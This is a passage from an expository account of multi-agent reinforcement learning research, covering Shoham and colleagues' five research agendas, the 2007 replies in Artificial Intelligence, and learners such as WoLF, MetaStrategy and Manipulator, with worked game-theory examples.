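The *prescriptive, cooperative* agenda is the earlier draft's distributed control agenda, with Crites and Barto's elevator control as an example. The test now weighs the value of the joint policy that the controllers reach against the computation, communication and learning time they need to reach it.

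Finally, under the *prescriptive, non-cooperative* agenda, a designer asks how a single agent can earn a high reward against a chosen class of opponents, and now must also justify that class as reasonable and interesting. Convergence to an equilibrium has no value in itself here. Shoham and colleagues discuss several definitions of a high reward, including no regret and Bowling and Veloso's standard, which requires a best response only if the opponent's policy becomes stationary. They credit Bowling and Veloso's standard as the first formal criterion in AI, but consider it too weak where opponents never become stationary, and too strong because it demands an exact best response without limiting the opponent's strategy. Their own alternative, which Powers and Shoham introduced in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, combines near-best payoffs against a target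 class with safety against all other opponents and good results in self-play.

### Minimax-Q, Nash-Q and fictitious play under the agendas

The article assigns fictitious play to the computational agenda, at least for its original purpose, but doesn't classify minimax-Q or Nash-Q. In 2003 the critics had placed minimax-Q under what is now the non-cooperative prescriptive agenda. That fits the policy minimax-Q is meant to learn. However, Littman and Szepesvári's theorem covers only the Q-table, not the agent's reward, so it is a result for the computational agenda. R-max has a guarantee about reward, so it meets the prescriptive test more directly.

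Under the computational agenda, Nash-Q can also be judged as a method for finding an equilibrium of a Markov game whose rewards and transitions are unknown. This is a reasonable goal, and the choice among several equilibria matters less because any one of them would count as a solution. Nash-Q still does only moderately well by this standard, because its convergence proof applies only under narrow conditions and it must compute an equilibrium after every move. Even a correct equilibrium would not tell a single agent how to play against opponents who don't follow it.

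Fictitious play is the best example of why the agendas need separating, because one can judge it under any of them. Two players using it in rock-paper-scissors will end up choosing each move about a third of the time, which counts as success if the aim is to compute the equilibrium. It is a terrible way to play for money, because an opponent who keeps the same counts can predict nearly every move. It can also fail among partners with a common goal, as it did for the two robots that kept choosing different sides of an obstacle.

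### What changed after 2003

All four problems of the draft survive in the article, three of them under new names.

| 2003 draft | 2007 article |
|---|---|
| (absent) | Computational |
| Descriptive | Descriptive |
| Equilibrium agenda | Normative |
| Distributed AI agenda | Prescriptive, cooperative |
| AI agenda | Prescriptive, non-cooperative |

The draft had singled out the AI agenda as most suitable for the field. In the article, Shoham and colleagues didn't rank the five agendas and accepted that people may differ over their importance, though their own research belonged to the last. In 2003 they had seen no role for equilibrium in distributed control, but in the article they wrote that there is rarely one.

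The treatment of Nash-Q changed most. The draft criticized it point by point, while the article mentions it only briefly, among approaches that had fared less well. Shoham and colleagues add that nothing in the article should belittle the field's achievements. They say that if work falls outside the five agendas, either the list needs to be longer or the work needs a better foundation. The later survey *Multiagent Learning Paradigms* cites the five agendas in describing the questions the field is trying to answer.

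The criticism itself is only slightly softer. According to the article's summary, the field can't advance by inventing arbitrary learning strategies and checking whether they sometimes converge to a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. This description fits much of the work on Nash-Q, which the summary doesn't name, and much of game theory.

Shoham and colleagues added that a formal criterion isn't enough, because many algorithms that satisfy one fail in practice, while others succeed without satisfying one. They recommended testing each new algorithm against the leading alternatives over a wide range of games, as they had done with games from GAMUT, a public collection. No similar collection of learning algorithms existed, so they had to program the competing algorithms themselves.

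## The replies of 2007

The article by Shoham and colleagues opened a special issue of *Artificial Intelligence* (volume 171, number 7), edited by Rakesh Vohra and Michael Wellman. Athabasca University's course page *Multiagent learning* lists eleven replies by economists, engineers and computer scientists. The contributors included Michael Littman and Amy Greenwald, whose algorithms the critics had questioned. The disputes were mostly about the list of agendas and how equilibrium and regret are still useful.

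### Robot soccer and other problems too large to solve

Stone agreed that the field should clarify its goals. He objected that Shoham and colleagues described all of multi-agent learning in the language of game theory, and that even the exceptions they allowed were types of game.

Stone's example was robot soccer. In the simulated matches of RoboCup, an annual competition, each player has 10 teammates and 11 opponents and decides ten times a second where to run or whether to kick. The choices are continuous, the players have incomplete information, and chance affects the results. One can model such a match as a formal game, but Stone saw little hope of finding an equilibrium or any other optimal solution with the methods of the time.

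Littman's soccer game has 760 states, whereas 22 players on a field of only 20 squares could arrange themselves in about 4 × 10²⁸ ways if they could share squares. If each player had five actions, every arrangement would allow 2.4 quadrillion joint actions. A table like minimax-Q's would need an entry for every combination of arrangement and joint action.

Stone's own simulated players learned how and where to pass against particular opponents without explicitly modeling the effects of their actions or what the opponents would do. The main difficulty was deciding which parts of the problem to learn. That decision comes before any question about convergence or best responses, and none of the five agendas covers it.

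He also disputed one of game theory's best-known successes, the design of the US government's radio spectrum auctions. In his view, theorists had to simplify the bidding so much that bidders repeatedly found ways to exploit the rules.

Shoham and colleagues had already conceded part of this when they wrote, in a passage Stone quotes, that equilibrium gives little guidance in complex games. In their fifth agenda, which Stone allowed might be an exception to his complaint, the goal is only to earn high reward against a chosen class of opponents, and a soccer team can pursue that without computing an equilibrium. But his point about formulation stands, because writing out the strategies and payoffs of a 22-player match does not help anyone decide what the players should learn.

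Stone made two smaller corrections. He argued that learning and teaching are less inseparable than the article claimed, because an agent can learn without a teacher, even though teaching requires a learner. The article also said that there was no a priori reason to expect single-agent methods to work with several agents. Stone replied that there was no a priori reason to expect them to fail either, and that they could be useful first attempts. Crites and Barto's elevator controllers, a team of ordinary Q-learners, support this second point.

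Shie Mannor and Jeff Shamma presented challenges from engineering applications and stressed that these usually rest on different assumptions from the models in economic game theory. Elevator control is one example, because Crites and Barto chose the reward signal themselves, while an economist has to take people's payoffs as given.

### Modelling and design

In *Agendas for Multi-Agent Learning*, the longer version of his reply, Gordon (2006) proposed two additional agendas for the work that comes before learning starts. The first, modelling, covers much of what Stone found missing. A team of robots playing capture the flag could reason about laser readings and motor torques, or about behaviours such as "patrol" and "chase". The first description is more accurate, but a team using the second would probably play better, because nobody can compute with the first. Engineers had few general principles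 for deciding when they could safely ignore other agents or model them more simply.

The second agenda, design, is about changing the situation. The robots' designer could give them radios, or tell them in advance how to break ties. A tie-breaking rule would be enough for the two friends who couldn't choose between the café and the station.

Gordon also wanted a stronger test of learning, and he used a game between two people who go out every weekend to explain why:

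| Weekend outing | Opera | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Opera** | 3, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 4, 3 |

With Gordon's discount factor of 0.99, a payoff of 1 every weekend is worth 100 in total. Each player can guarantee an average of 12/7 a weekend, or about 171 in total. (Gordon gives 166.67, which doesn't match his payoffs.) The mixed equilibrium of the stage game gives each player exactly this much. Two learners who settled on it would satisfy most of the criteria then in use: a Nash equilibrium of the stage game and of the repeated game, a correlated equilibrium, and an average regret of zero. Yet they would go to the same event less than half the time, and each would do slightly better if both chose by tossing their own coins. If they alternated together between opera and football, each could get about 350.

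Gordon therefore proposed that learners should converge to an equilibrium on the Pareto frontier, where no other equilibrium gives one player more without giving another less. In the weekend game, every such equilibrium is worth at least 300 to each player. He also required subgame perfection, meaning players make only threats they would be willing to carry out. If one player still gets 300 and the other 400, he would attribute the difference to negotiating skill rather than a failure to learn.

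The algorithms that met the first requirement did so only when all players used the same or very similar rules. Shoham and colleagues had questioned such self-play, and Gordon acknowledged the weakness. He didn't know what one would have to assume about other learners to prove more.

His main example is a factory with no storage space, whose suppliers deliver parts by robotic truck just when they are needed. One possible equilibrium leaves the factory and all the trucks idle. He worked through the problem in stages:

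1. He simplified the model by assuming that the factory can sell everything it makes and that prices change slowly.
2. He designed a market in which each truck pays for a part when it collects it and receives money when it delivers.
3. He let the factory and suppliers bargain over a delivery schedule and a price list by making alternating offers. If they never agree, they follow a default plan that the designer has announced.
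4. He left the trucks to learn their routes. Each adds up the past costs of every road, adds some random noise, and takes the tour that then looks cheapest.

With suitable rules, the bargaining in the third stage has a single equilibrium, which maximises the product of the players' gains over the default plan. In the weekend game, if the default gives each player 12/7, each ends up with 3.5, the same as from alternating. If the default gives 2 to the football lover and 1.5 to the opera lover, they end up with 3.75 and 3.25. The designer's choice of default therefore affects how much each player gets, even if the players never carry it out.

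The factory design shows how much of the difficulty a designer can remove before any agent learns, but it exists only on paper and doesn't show that the approach works in practice. The proposal is compatible with the 2007 article, which had left room for more agendas. Gordon also pointed out that when agents do badly, one can't tell whether the model or the learning algorithm is at fault.

### Evolution, auctions and the school run

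In *What evolutionary game theory tells us about multiagent learning*, Karl Tuyls and Simon Parsons (2007) doubted that one can sort research into agendas at all. They compared the field to a lamb stew, in which every ingredient takes on the flavour of the rest. They admitted that Shoham and colleagues had only implied that their classification was complete.

Their own subject, evolutionary game theory, describes a population in which successful strategies spread. In its basic equation, the replicator dynamics,

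rate of change of a strategy's share = share × (its payoff − the average payoff)

In a population where half the members cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and half defect, with the payoffs used earlier, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 3, so the overall average is 2.25. The cooperators' share therefore falls at a rate of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375, and it keeps falling until everyone defects. A population of only cooperators would also stay unchanged, since it has no defectors to multiply, but adding a few defectors would upset it.

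Every Nash equilibrium is a resting point of the replicator dynamics, and every resting point to which the population returns after a small disturbance is a Nash equilibrium. Tuyls and Parsons concluded that equilibria deserve more attention than the critics gave them. The argument is weaker for zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, the product of the three shares never changes, so a population that starts with unequal shares circles the equilibrium without getting closer to it.

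Parsons and two colleagues had used the method to compare two kinds of market in which traders could bid honestly, use an automated strategy, or use a rule that imitates human bidders. When half of the ten traders started with the automated strategy and half with the human-like rule, the model predicted that all ten would end up using the automated strategy in a market that matches buyers and sellers at fixed times. In a market where trades can happen at any moment, it predicted that all ten would end up using the human-like rule. The analysis computes a property of a game, predicts behaviour, and can help a designer choose between the markets, so it belongs to several agendas. Tuyls and Parsons thought that such mixtures made it even more important for researchers to state their aims, which was the critics' main request.

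Tuyls and Parsons disagreed more directly with Shoham and colleagues about cooperation. Shoham and colleagues saw little role for equilibrium in distributed control, because the agents can't depart from their programs. Tuyls and Parsons replied with the example of a school run. Suppose that driving one's own children takes 20 minutes and driving a neighbour's as well takes 30. Two families who take turns each spend an average of 15 minutes a day, though on their day to drive, either parent could save 10 minutes by leaving the neighbour's children behind. The arrangement looks like distributed control, but it lasts only while both families have a reason to keep to it, and we can use equilibrium analysis to check whether they do.

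The two sides were partly using the same term for different things. The critics' remark is correct if a single designer controls every agent, and the parents have no such designer. But Tuyls and Parsons were thinking of software agents that act for different owners and must cooperate with some agents and compete with others. The division into cooperative and non-cooperative agendas doesn't suit those systems well. Tuyls and Stone later tried to bring the field's different approaches into one framework in *Multiagent Learning Paradigms*.

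### Should learning rules be in equilibrium with each other?

The contributors disagreed about the normative agenda, the study of sets of learning rules that no player would want to deviate from. Tuyls and Parsons thought it had less to offer than the descriptive agenda. Tuomas Sandholm wanted more normative work, arguing that in many non-cooperative settings, and perhaps most, researchers should treat learning as a strategic choice. He also asked designers to state their criteria clearly and use them to guide the design of the algorithm. He considered some criteria in the literature poorly motivated.

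Brafman and Tennenholtz, who had devised R-max, had already proposed a version, the efficient learning equilibrium, in 2004. As Gordon summarises it, each agent chooses a learning algorithm before seeing the game, and no agent would gain much by switching after finding out what the others chose.

This could work in the prisoner's dilemma with a simple rule. Two players who don't know the payoffs spend four rounds trying the four outcomes in an agreed order and then cooperate. If either departs from the plan, the other defects forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, neither player can gain by leaving the plan, even in the round where following it means cooperating with a defector. Cooperating in that round gives up a payoff of 1, but refusing would forfeit all the later cooperation. An efficient learning equilibrium must work in a whole class of games, not just one.

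Gordon had two reservations about the version that leads to Pareto-dominant outcomes. It can require the players to pay each other, which isn't always possible, and a player might not want to carry out a punishment when the time came.

The last article in the issue was Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz's *Learning equilibrium as a generalization of learning to optimize*. In a learning equilibrium, no agent gains by switching to a different learning rule. With only one agent, this means the agent's rule is optimal, so learning equilibrium and learning to optimize coincide.

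In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2007) explained that economists study learning mainly to find out when play will come to resemble an equilibrium. They objected that assuming the learning rules are already in equilibrium "begs the question", since nothing ensures that players would start with matching rules.

This is decisive if the aim is to predict what people do, but much less so for software. Designers could deliberately adopt a published rule as a standard if nobody gains by abandoning it. But the rule would help only if the designers knew that the others had adopted it too, just as the players in the four-round plan must know the agreed order.

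### Large populations

Fudenberg and Levine agreed with much of the 2007 article, including its complaint about a rush to equilibrium. They also thought it pointless to study whether arbitrary learning rules converge. But they argued that the importance of teaching depends on how players meet, and that the article had paid little attention to this.

In the article's teaching example, the row player gives up 1 point by playing Up instead of Down, to try to move the column player from Left to Right. Suppose, generously, that a single Up moves a partner to Right forever, which gives the row player 2 extra points each time the two meet. With a fixed partner and a discount factor of 0.9, this future gain is worth up to 18 points. If the row player instead meets one of 1,000 column players at random each round, it is worth at most 0.018 points. That is less than the 1 point given up, so a player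 loses little by maximising the payoff of the current round. Fudenberg and Levine mention an exception for a player who discounts the future very little.

The critics had left open why researchers kept to two players. Larger groups remove a difficulty that the article had emphasized strongly. In such groups, simple rules such as smooth fictitious play are reasonable, even though a bully could exploit them in a fixed pair.

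Erev and Roth report an experiment that separates the two situations. People played 300 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Each player earned 1 if both cooperated and lost 1 if both defected, while a lone defector gained 10 at the other's expense. People cooperated in 65 per cent of the last 50 rounds when partners stayed the same, but in 15 per cent when the experimenter reshuffled the pairs after every round, although each player still had one chance in three of meeting the same partner again.

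Models without foresight predict that cooperation declines with experience, so they fail for fixed pairs and do much better for shuffled ones. Other things besides group size also matter. In another experiment, people changed partners after every ten rounds and knew it, and they learned to cooperate early in each block and defect near the end.

### How well do simple models predict people?

The critics had accused some game theorists of proving theorems about learning rules without checking that anyone learns that way. Erev and Roth describe a model that had passed such a test. A player with two actions keeps a score q for each and a measure S of recent regret, and chooses action k with probability

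P(k) = exp(λqₖ/S) / Σ exp(λqⱼ/S), summed over both actions j

After each round, each action's score moves 45 per cent of the way towards what that action earned or would have earned. S moves by the same fraction towards the player's regret, which is the difference between the best available payoff and the payoff received. The constant λ is 2.7. Less recent regret means a lower S, which makes the player more likely to choose the action with the higher score. If one action's score is 1 point higher than the other's, the player chooses it 73 per cent of the time when S is 2.7 and 88 per cent of the time when S is 1.35.

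Both constants came from a study of individual decisions, so nobody had adjusted them to fit the games. The test used ten randomly selected constant-sum games, which are equivalent to zero-sum games. Erev and Roth measured accuracy as the number of pairs of people one would have to watch before their average behaviour predicted another pair better than the model does. This number was 16.7 for the learning model and 1.17 for equilibrium.

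Equilibrium predicted a pair's behaviour slightly better than watching one other pair would, in the games where it works best as advice. The result supports the decision to separate descriptive from prescriptive work. It is weaker evidence for this particular model because, as Fudenberg and Levine note, many plausible learning rules behave alike in simple settings.

Fudenberg and Levine also criticised the article's example of the rock-paper-scissors championship. Somebody has to win a tournament even if everyone plays at random, so the winner's success is weak evidence about equilibrium. The question is whether the players as a group resemble an equilibrium, and showing that they don't requires finding a strategy that does better on average against the whole field. This is a fair objection to the anecdote about the Toronto lawyer, but the contests between programs meet this standard, since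 the best program beat the field by a wide margin.

They added that most game theorists don't regard equilibrium as the behaviour of perfectly informed players. Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had interpreted their theory that way, but it is a useful interpretation only in two-player zero-sum games. John Nash realised that in other games something has to coordinate what the players expect of each other.

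### When can learners reach a Nash equilibrium?

In *The Possible and the Impossible in Multi-Agent Learning*, the economist Peyton Young (2007) asks what learners can achieve in principle. He begins with a negative result that he and Dean Foster published in 2001. Two players each know their own payoffs, but the other's could lie anywhere in some interval. Each forecasts the other's moves from the history of play and follows a plan that is exactly optimal given that forecast. There is then a positive probability that at least one player never learns to predict well, even on average, and that play never converges to an equilibrium of the repeated game. If the interval is small enough, this is certain.

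A version of matching pennies suggests why. Suppose player 1 wins 1.1 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails, and loses 1 for a mismatch. Player 1 has a reason to mix only if both choices are equally good, which requires player 2 to show heads with probability 2/4.1, or about 0.488. Player 2 doesn't know about the extra 0.1, so has no way to choose exactly this probability. If player 2 mixes evenly, heads is slightly better for player 1, who then shows heads every time. Player 2 can easily predict this and switches to tails, so both players' forecasts are out of date again.

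Young considered ignorance of the other's payoffs realistic and exact optimisation unrealistic. He and Foster had shown in 2003 that players who optimise only approximately can escape the problem by testing hypotheses:

1. Choose at random a model of the opponent, in the form of a fixed mixed strategy.
2. Play an approximate best response to it.
3. In each round, start a test with probability 1/s.
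4. During a test, record the opponent's moves for s rounds. If their frequencies differ from the model by more than a tolerance τ, return to the first step. Otherwise keep the model.

If s is large and τ is small, the players are close to an equilibrium of the stage game in almost every round. In any finite game, if they raise s and lower τ slowly enough, their play converges in probability to the set of Nash equilibria.

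A second method, regret testing, doesn't need a model of the opponent. The player picks a mixed strategy at random, uses it for s rounds, and computes the regret for each action. If any regret exceeds a tolerance, the player picks a new strategy at random. This works in every finite two-player game, including the general-sum games in which Nash-Q had no guarantee, but it applies only to repeated games.

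Both methods find an equilibrium by chance. In rock-paper-scissors, a player whose probabilities have two decimal places can choose among 5,151 mixed strategies, so two players have 26.5 million combinations. Each attempt lasts s rounds, and Young gives no bound on how long the search takes.

The random search is essential, however. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2006 that no rule that depends only on a player's own payoffs and the last s rounds of play can converge in every game. Their result does not apply to regret testers, which also remember the mixed strategy they drew at random.

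These theorems show that equilibrium can be reached, but not why anyone should want to reach it, which was the critics' question. In the prisoner's dilemma, two regret testers end up defecting almost all the time, as other no-regret learners do.

Young did answer another of the critics' questions, which was why researchers study strategies rather than payoffs. A high payoff is a clear goal for a single agent, but in a game each agent's payoff depends on what the others are trying to do. Requiring only that payoffs match those of some equilibrium of the repeated game is a very weak test, because by the folk theorem almost any payoffs above the minimax values would pass. Gordon's demand for Pareto-dominant equilibria is one way to make the test harder.

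A third possibility is to give up Nash equilibrium as the target. When all players use Hart and Mas-Colell's regret rule, the frequencies of their joint actions approach the set of what Young calls coarse correlated equilibria. A distribution φ over joint actions belongs to this set if no player would earn more by ignoring it and always playing one fixed action a′:

Σ φ(a, o) Rᵢ(a, o) ≥ Σ φ(a, o) Rᵢ(a′, o), summed over player i's actions a and the others' actions o

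In an ordinary correlated equilibrium, players must also be willing to follow their own recommendation after hearing it. Suppose two people playing rock-paper-scissors always tie, a third of the time on each move. Each earns 0, and any fixed move would also average 0 against the other's moves, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player told to play rock knows that the other will play rock too, and would rather play paper. Young conjectured that coarse correlated equilibrium might describe how people play in experiments, and knew of no systematic test.

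### Can regret allow for the opponent's reactions?

The critics had objected that regret is calculated with the opponent's moves held fixed, so steady cooperation with tit-for-tat counts as a mistake. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman (2007), in *A Hierarchy of Prescriptive Goals for Multiagent Learning*, accepted that minimising regret gives only limited guarantees, because it assumes nothing about the adversary. They saw this lack of assumptions as a way to avoid a symmetry in the problem, where the opponent may be another learner facing the same task. Their hierarchy of goals runs from basic regret minimisation towards the payoffs available to agents that could also guarantee convergence to an equilibrium.

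Gordon suggested a modest repair to Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, in which the regrets normally start at 0. If they start at −40 instead, the learner can choose any action until one of them becomes positive. In the weekend game, no regret can grow by more than 4 per weekend, so the learner can keep choosing the opera for at least ten weekends. If the partner comes along, both keep going to the opera. Otherwise, the learner eventually begins to randomise. The lower starting value doesn't affect the long-run guarantee, because 40 points spread over enough rounds come to almost nothing per round.

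This helps only if the teaching leads to an outcome where the teacher is already making a best reply. Going to the opera with a partner who is there adds no regret, but cooperating with a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma adds 2 points of regret per round, so the 40 points run out after twenty rounds and the learner starts to defect.

Yu-Han Chang defended regret in his reply, *No regrets about no-regret*. *Hedged Learning* (Chang and Kaelbling, 2005) had already extended the approach with longer playing horizons and with "experts", candidate strategies that learn as they play.

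Against tit-for-tat, a learner can discover that cooperation is better if it commits to one action for ten rounds at a time and compares the payoffs it receives. Defecting for ten rounds earns at most 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points. Cooperating for ten rounds earns at least 27, even if the learner defected just before and gets 0 in the first round. The comparison works because each stretch is long enough to include the opponent's reaction. However, if the opponent responds to any defection by defecting forever, the learner can only find that out by defecting, which ends cooperation for good.

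## Judging learners by how they do against other agents, 2001 to 2026

Trying out an action for ten rounds works against tit-for-tat but not against an opponent who never forgives a defection, so a test of learners has to specify the opponents. Bowling and Veloso (2001), in *Rational and Convergent Learning in Stochastic Games*, proposed two requirements:

- Rationality: if the other players settle on stationary policies, the learner settles on a best response to them.
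- Convergence: the learner settles on a stationary policy, at least against opponents who use some specified kind of learning rule.

For convergence, they concentrated on self-play.

Earlier algorithms were not both rational and convergent. Q-learning is rational because stationary opponents turn the game into an MDP. But two Q-learners can't settle in matching pennies, because the only equilibrium is mixed and each learner favours a single action. Minimax-Q converges but isn't rational, because it aims for the same policy whatever the opponent does. Littman had wanted this for safety, but it is a fault by Bowling and Veloso's standard.

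### Win or learn fast

Satinder Singh, Michael Kearns and Yishay Mansour had already studied a rational learner that can play mixed strategies. It uses gradient ascent, repeatedly shifting its strategy slightly in the direction that would raise its expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy.

In matching pennies, let x be player 1's probability of heads minus one half, and let y be the same for player 2. Player 1's expected payoff is 4xy and player 2's is −4xy. If the players' learning rates are ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, their strategies change as follows:

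rate of change of x = 4ℓ₁y

rate of change of y = −4ℓ₂x

With equal and constant learning rates, x² + y² never changes, so the strategies circle the equilibrium at x = y = 0 without getting closer to it. The players' average payoffs still approach the equilibrium value.

Bowling and Veloso's rule, "win or learn fast" (WoLF), gives a player a low learning rate while it is winning and a high one while it is losing. A player is winning if its strategy earns more against the opponent's current strategy than its equilibrium strategy would. In matching pennies the equilibrium strategy always earns 0, so player 1 is winning when x and y have the same sign. x moves away from 0 while player 1 is winning and back towards 0 while it is losing, so under WoLF the player drifts away from the equilibrium slowly and returns quickly.

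If both players learn twice as fast when losing, each full turn around the equilibrium leaves them a quarter as far from it as before. For example, if player 1 starts by showing heads 70 per cent of the time and player 2 half the time, player 1's probability of heads is 55 per cent after one turn and about 51 per cent after two.

*Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate* (Bowling and Veloso, 2002) proved that the rule converges in self-play for repeated games with two players and two actions each. The proof assumes infinitely small steps and players who know an equilibrium to compare themselves with. The practical version, which Bab and Brafman later tested against minimax-Q and R-max, compares the current policy with the learner's average policy instead. Bowling and Veloso proved that this version is rational, but their evidence that it converges came from experiments.

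Conitzer and Sandholm's AWESOME met both requirements in every finite repeated game. Its name, short for "adapt when everybody is stationary, otherwise move to equilibrium", roughly describes how it works.

### Targeted optimality, safety and compatibility

Bowling and Veloso's requirements don't constrain a learner's payoffs if even one opponent keeps changing its strategy. Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, warned that a clever opponent could use this gap to exploit such learners, as a program by Chang and Kaelbling had already done to learners similar to WoLF.

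Settling on a stationary policy can also lower the players' payoffs. In Powers and Shoham's version of chicken, a driver who dares alone gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each gets 2 if both yield and 0 if both dare. Two players who take turns daring average 2.5 each. If both instead dare with the same fixed probability in every round, they average at most about 2.08 each, which they reach by daring a sixth of the time.

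Powers and Shoham therefore set requirements for the learner's reward rather than its behaviour. Their 2005 criteria were:

- Targeted optimality: against any opponent in a chosen target class, the learner's average payoff comes within ε of what a best response would earn.
- Safety: against any opponent at all, its average payoff is at least its security level minus ε.
- Compatibility: in self-play, each copy earns, to within ε, at least as much as in its worst Nash equilibrium, leaving out any equilibrium that another one improves on for both players.

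The learner must meet these requirements with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of rounds polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of outcomes and the range of payoffs. The designer chooses the target class, so the criteria belong to the prescriptive, non-cooperative agenda, as Bowling and Veloso's do.

The compatibility requirement was weak. In chicken, a player's worst equilibrium is to yield while the other dares, which earns 1, and the safety requirement already guarantees that much. In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies that always defect pass the test. The 2007 version, auto-compatibility, requires the copies' average payoffs to be Pareto efficient, meaning that no outcome of the game gives one copy more without giving the other less. Two copies that always defect fail this version. In chicken, two copies still pass if one always dares and the other always yields, so the requirement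 doesn't ensure a fair division.

A learner also needs a chance to explore. Suppose the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma is one of two types. One type cooperates until the learner first defects, and then defects forever. The other cooperates until the learner first cooperates, and then defects forever. Whatever the learner's first move is, it would make one of these types defect forever, and the learner has to make it before it can know which type it faces. Powers and colleagues therefore compare the learner's payoff only with the best payoff still available after an initial period of exploration.

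They also considered the normative agenda's requirement that no player should gain by switching algorithms. Safety makes this impossible in chicken. A safe learner must earn at least about 1 against an opponent who always dares, and it can do so only by yielding. Anyone who knows that the opponent is safe will therefore always dare and collect nearly 4. If both players use safe algorithms, at least one would gain by switching, so no pair of safe algorithms can be in equilibrium in this game.

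### MetaStrategy and the GAMUT tournament

Powers and Shoham's first algorithm, MetaStrategy, has stationary opponents as its target class. It works for two players who know the payoffs, and combines bullying, best responses and minimax play:

1. It starts with BullyMixed, a version of Littman and Stone's Bully that can commit to a mixed strategy.
2. It continues for a second fixed period. If the bullying earns less than it should against an opponent who gives in, the algorithm switches, with some probability in each round, to a best response to the opponent's past moves.
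3. It then compares the opponent's early moves with its recent ones. If the frequencies are close, it treats the opponent as stationary and chooses a best response. If they differ but bullying has worked, it goes on bullying. Otherwise it plays the best response to the opponent's recent moves, and updates this every round.
4. It keeps to this choice for the rest of the game, but plays its minimax strategy for a while whenever its average payoff falls too far below its security level.

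The teaching game with the actions Up and Down shows why a bully might want to mix its actions. Always playing Up earns the row player 3. BullyMixed plays Up only a third of the time, just enough to keep Right a best reply. If the column player breaks the tie by playing Right, BullyMixed earns about 3.67 and the column player gets only 0.67.

The random switch in the second phase helps when two copies of the learner play chicken against each other. Both start by daring and earn 0. Eventually one yields, and the other learns that bullying works.

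Powers and Shoham state that MetaStrategy meets all three criteria, but omit the proof because of its length. MetaStrategy needs a number of rounds proportional to (b/ε)³/δ, where b is the range of the payoffs. Halving the permitted shortfall ε therefore makes the learning period eight times as long.

The tests of MetaStrategy used games from GAMUT, which generates random examples of 34 basic types of game and many variants. The eleven programs tested were MetaStrategy, six other learners (among them WoLF, fictitious play and Q-learning) and four fixed strategies (Bully, BullyMixed, minimax and a randomly chosen mixture). Each program played itself and the other ten. Each match lasted 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted.

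Averaged over the games, MetaStrategy earned the most against every opponent except itself. BullyMixed did better against MetaStrategy, which always yields to it and so gets the worse outcome in games like chicken. In self-play, MetaStrategy came a close second to Hyper-Q, a learner by Gerald Tesauro, while the two bully strategies finished near the bottom. MetaStrategy had the highest average in nearly all of 21 selected types of game.

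The tournament was a much broader test than the two or three grid games on which researchers had tested Nash-Q and Correlated-Q. Its scores still favour slow learners, because they ignore what a program lost in the first nine tenths of each match. The scores also depend on which programs are entered. For example, a designer who expected to meet mostly copies of MetaStrategy would do better to enter BullyMixed.

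### The folk theorem as a method

Even where MetaStrategy did well, it missed chances to cooperate, because it considered only stationary policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best response to every stationary opponent. The folk theorem shows how much higher payoffs can be when players can respond to each other's past moves.

Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma both cooperate, except that in every fourth round the second player defects while the first cooperates. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the first player averages 2.25 a round and the second 3.5. Both averages exceed the security level of 1, so the theorem implies that sufficiently patient players can sustain this pattern as a Nash equilibrium.

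In the proof, each player threatens to hold the other to its security level forever if the other departs from the pattern. The offender can gain only once, and loses something in every later cycle. Here the threat works at a discount factor of 0.9. The first player is most tempted to depart in the last round of mutual cooperation before the other's turn to defect, when keeping to the pattern is worth about 22.1 and defecting is worth 14.

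The same argument supports equal shares, or a pattern that favours the first player, so it doesn't tell the players which to expect.

Littman and Stone's *A Polynomial-Time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games* (2003) turned the theorem into a procedure for two players who care about their long-run average payoff. The procedure computes both players' security levels, looks for a repeating pattern of joint actions that gives both players more, and adds punishments long enough to deter departures from the pattern. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single defection gains 2 points and each round of punishment takes 2 points from the offender, so two rounds are enough. The two friends who disagree about where to meet could alternate between the café and the station.

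Enrique Munoz de Cote and Littman extended the approach to two-player Markov games in 2008. In a sense this was the general-sum result that Littman had lacked in 1994. But it belongs to the computational agenda, because the program needs a complete description of the game and both players must then follow the strategies it computes. An agent playing with an unfamiliar agent has to find out whether the other will agree to those strategies.

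### Opponents who remember

In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham combined the two lines of work. They enlarged the target class to opponents whose next move depends only on the last k rounds, such as tit-for-tat, for which k = 1.

Their algorithm, Manipulator, keeps the structure of MetaStrategy but replaces the bully with a version of Littman and Stone's Godfather, which offers a bargain and punishes refusal. Manipulator also counts what the opponent does after each recent history. If the opponent reacts only to the learner's moves, Manipulator looks for the repeating sequence of its own actions that would earn the most. Against tit-for-tat, that sequence is cooperating every round.

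The longer an opponent's memory, the more a learner has to explore to find out how it behaves. If the learner has two actions, an opponent that reacts to the learner's last move can be in two situations, but one that reacts to the last ten moves can be in 1,024. The learner has to try them all, because the opponent might do something useful in only one of them.

Chance makes the learner's task harder if the opponent also reacts to its own past moves. Powers and Shoham describe an opponent who, once cooperation has broken down, returns the learner's cooperation only with a small probability. If that probability is one in a thousand, the learner must cooperate for about 1,000 rounds on average, earning 0 each time, before the opponent cooperates again. Until then, the learner can't tell this opponent from one who never forgives.

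In a tournament on GAMUT games, Manipulator had the highest average in nearly every type of game and the best results in self-play. Godfather did better in the prisoner's dilemma because it sent a clearer message by not exploring and waited longer for the opponent to give way. The same behavior hurt its results in games where it needed to adapt.

Manipulator was much less impressive in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, where it had no bargain to offer its opponent. In zero-sum games, a Q-learner that included recent moves in its state earned more on average than any of the algorithms tested before it, but it lacked Manipulator's guarantees and did worse in general-sum games.

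### Outside the target class

A learner designed for a target class of opponents may face one outside that class. Only its safety guarantee then applies, and this may be far below what it could have earned. For example, a learner that targets stationary opponents is guaranteed only 1 a round against tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, though cooperation would earn 3. In a zero-sum game, it is guaranteed the minimax value, like a player trained by minimax-Q, but may fail to exploit a weak opponent.

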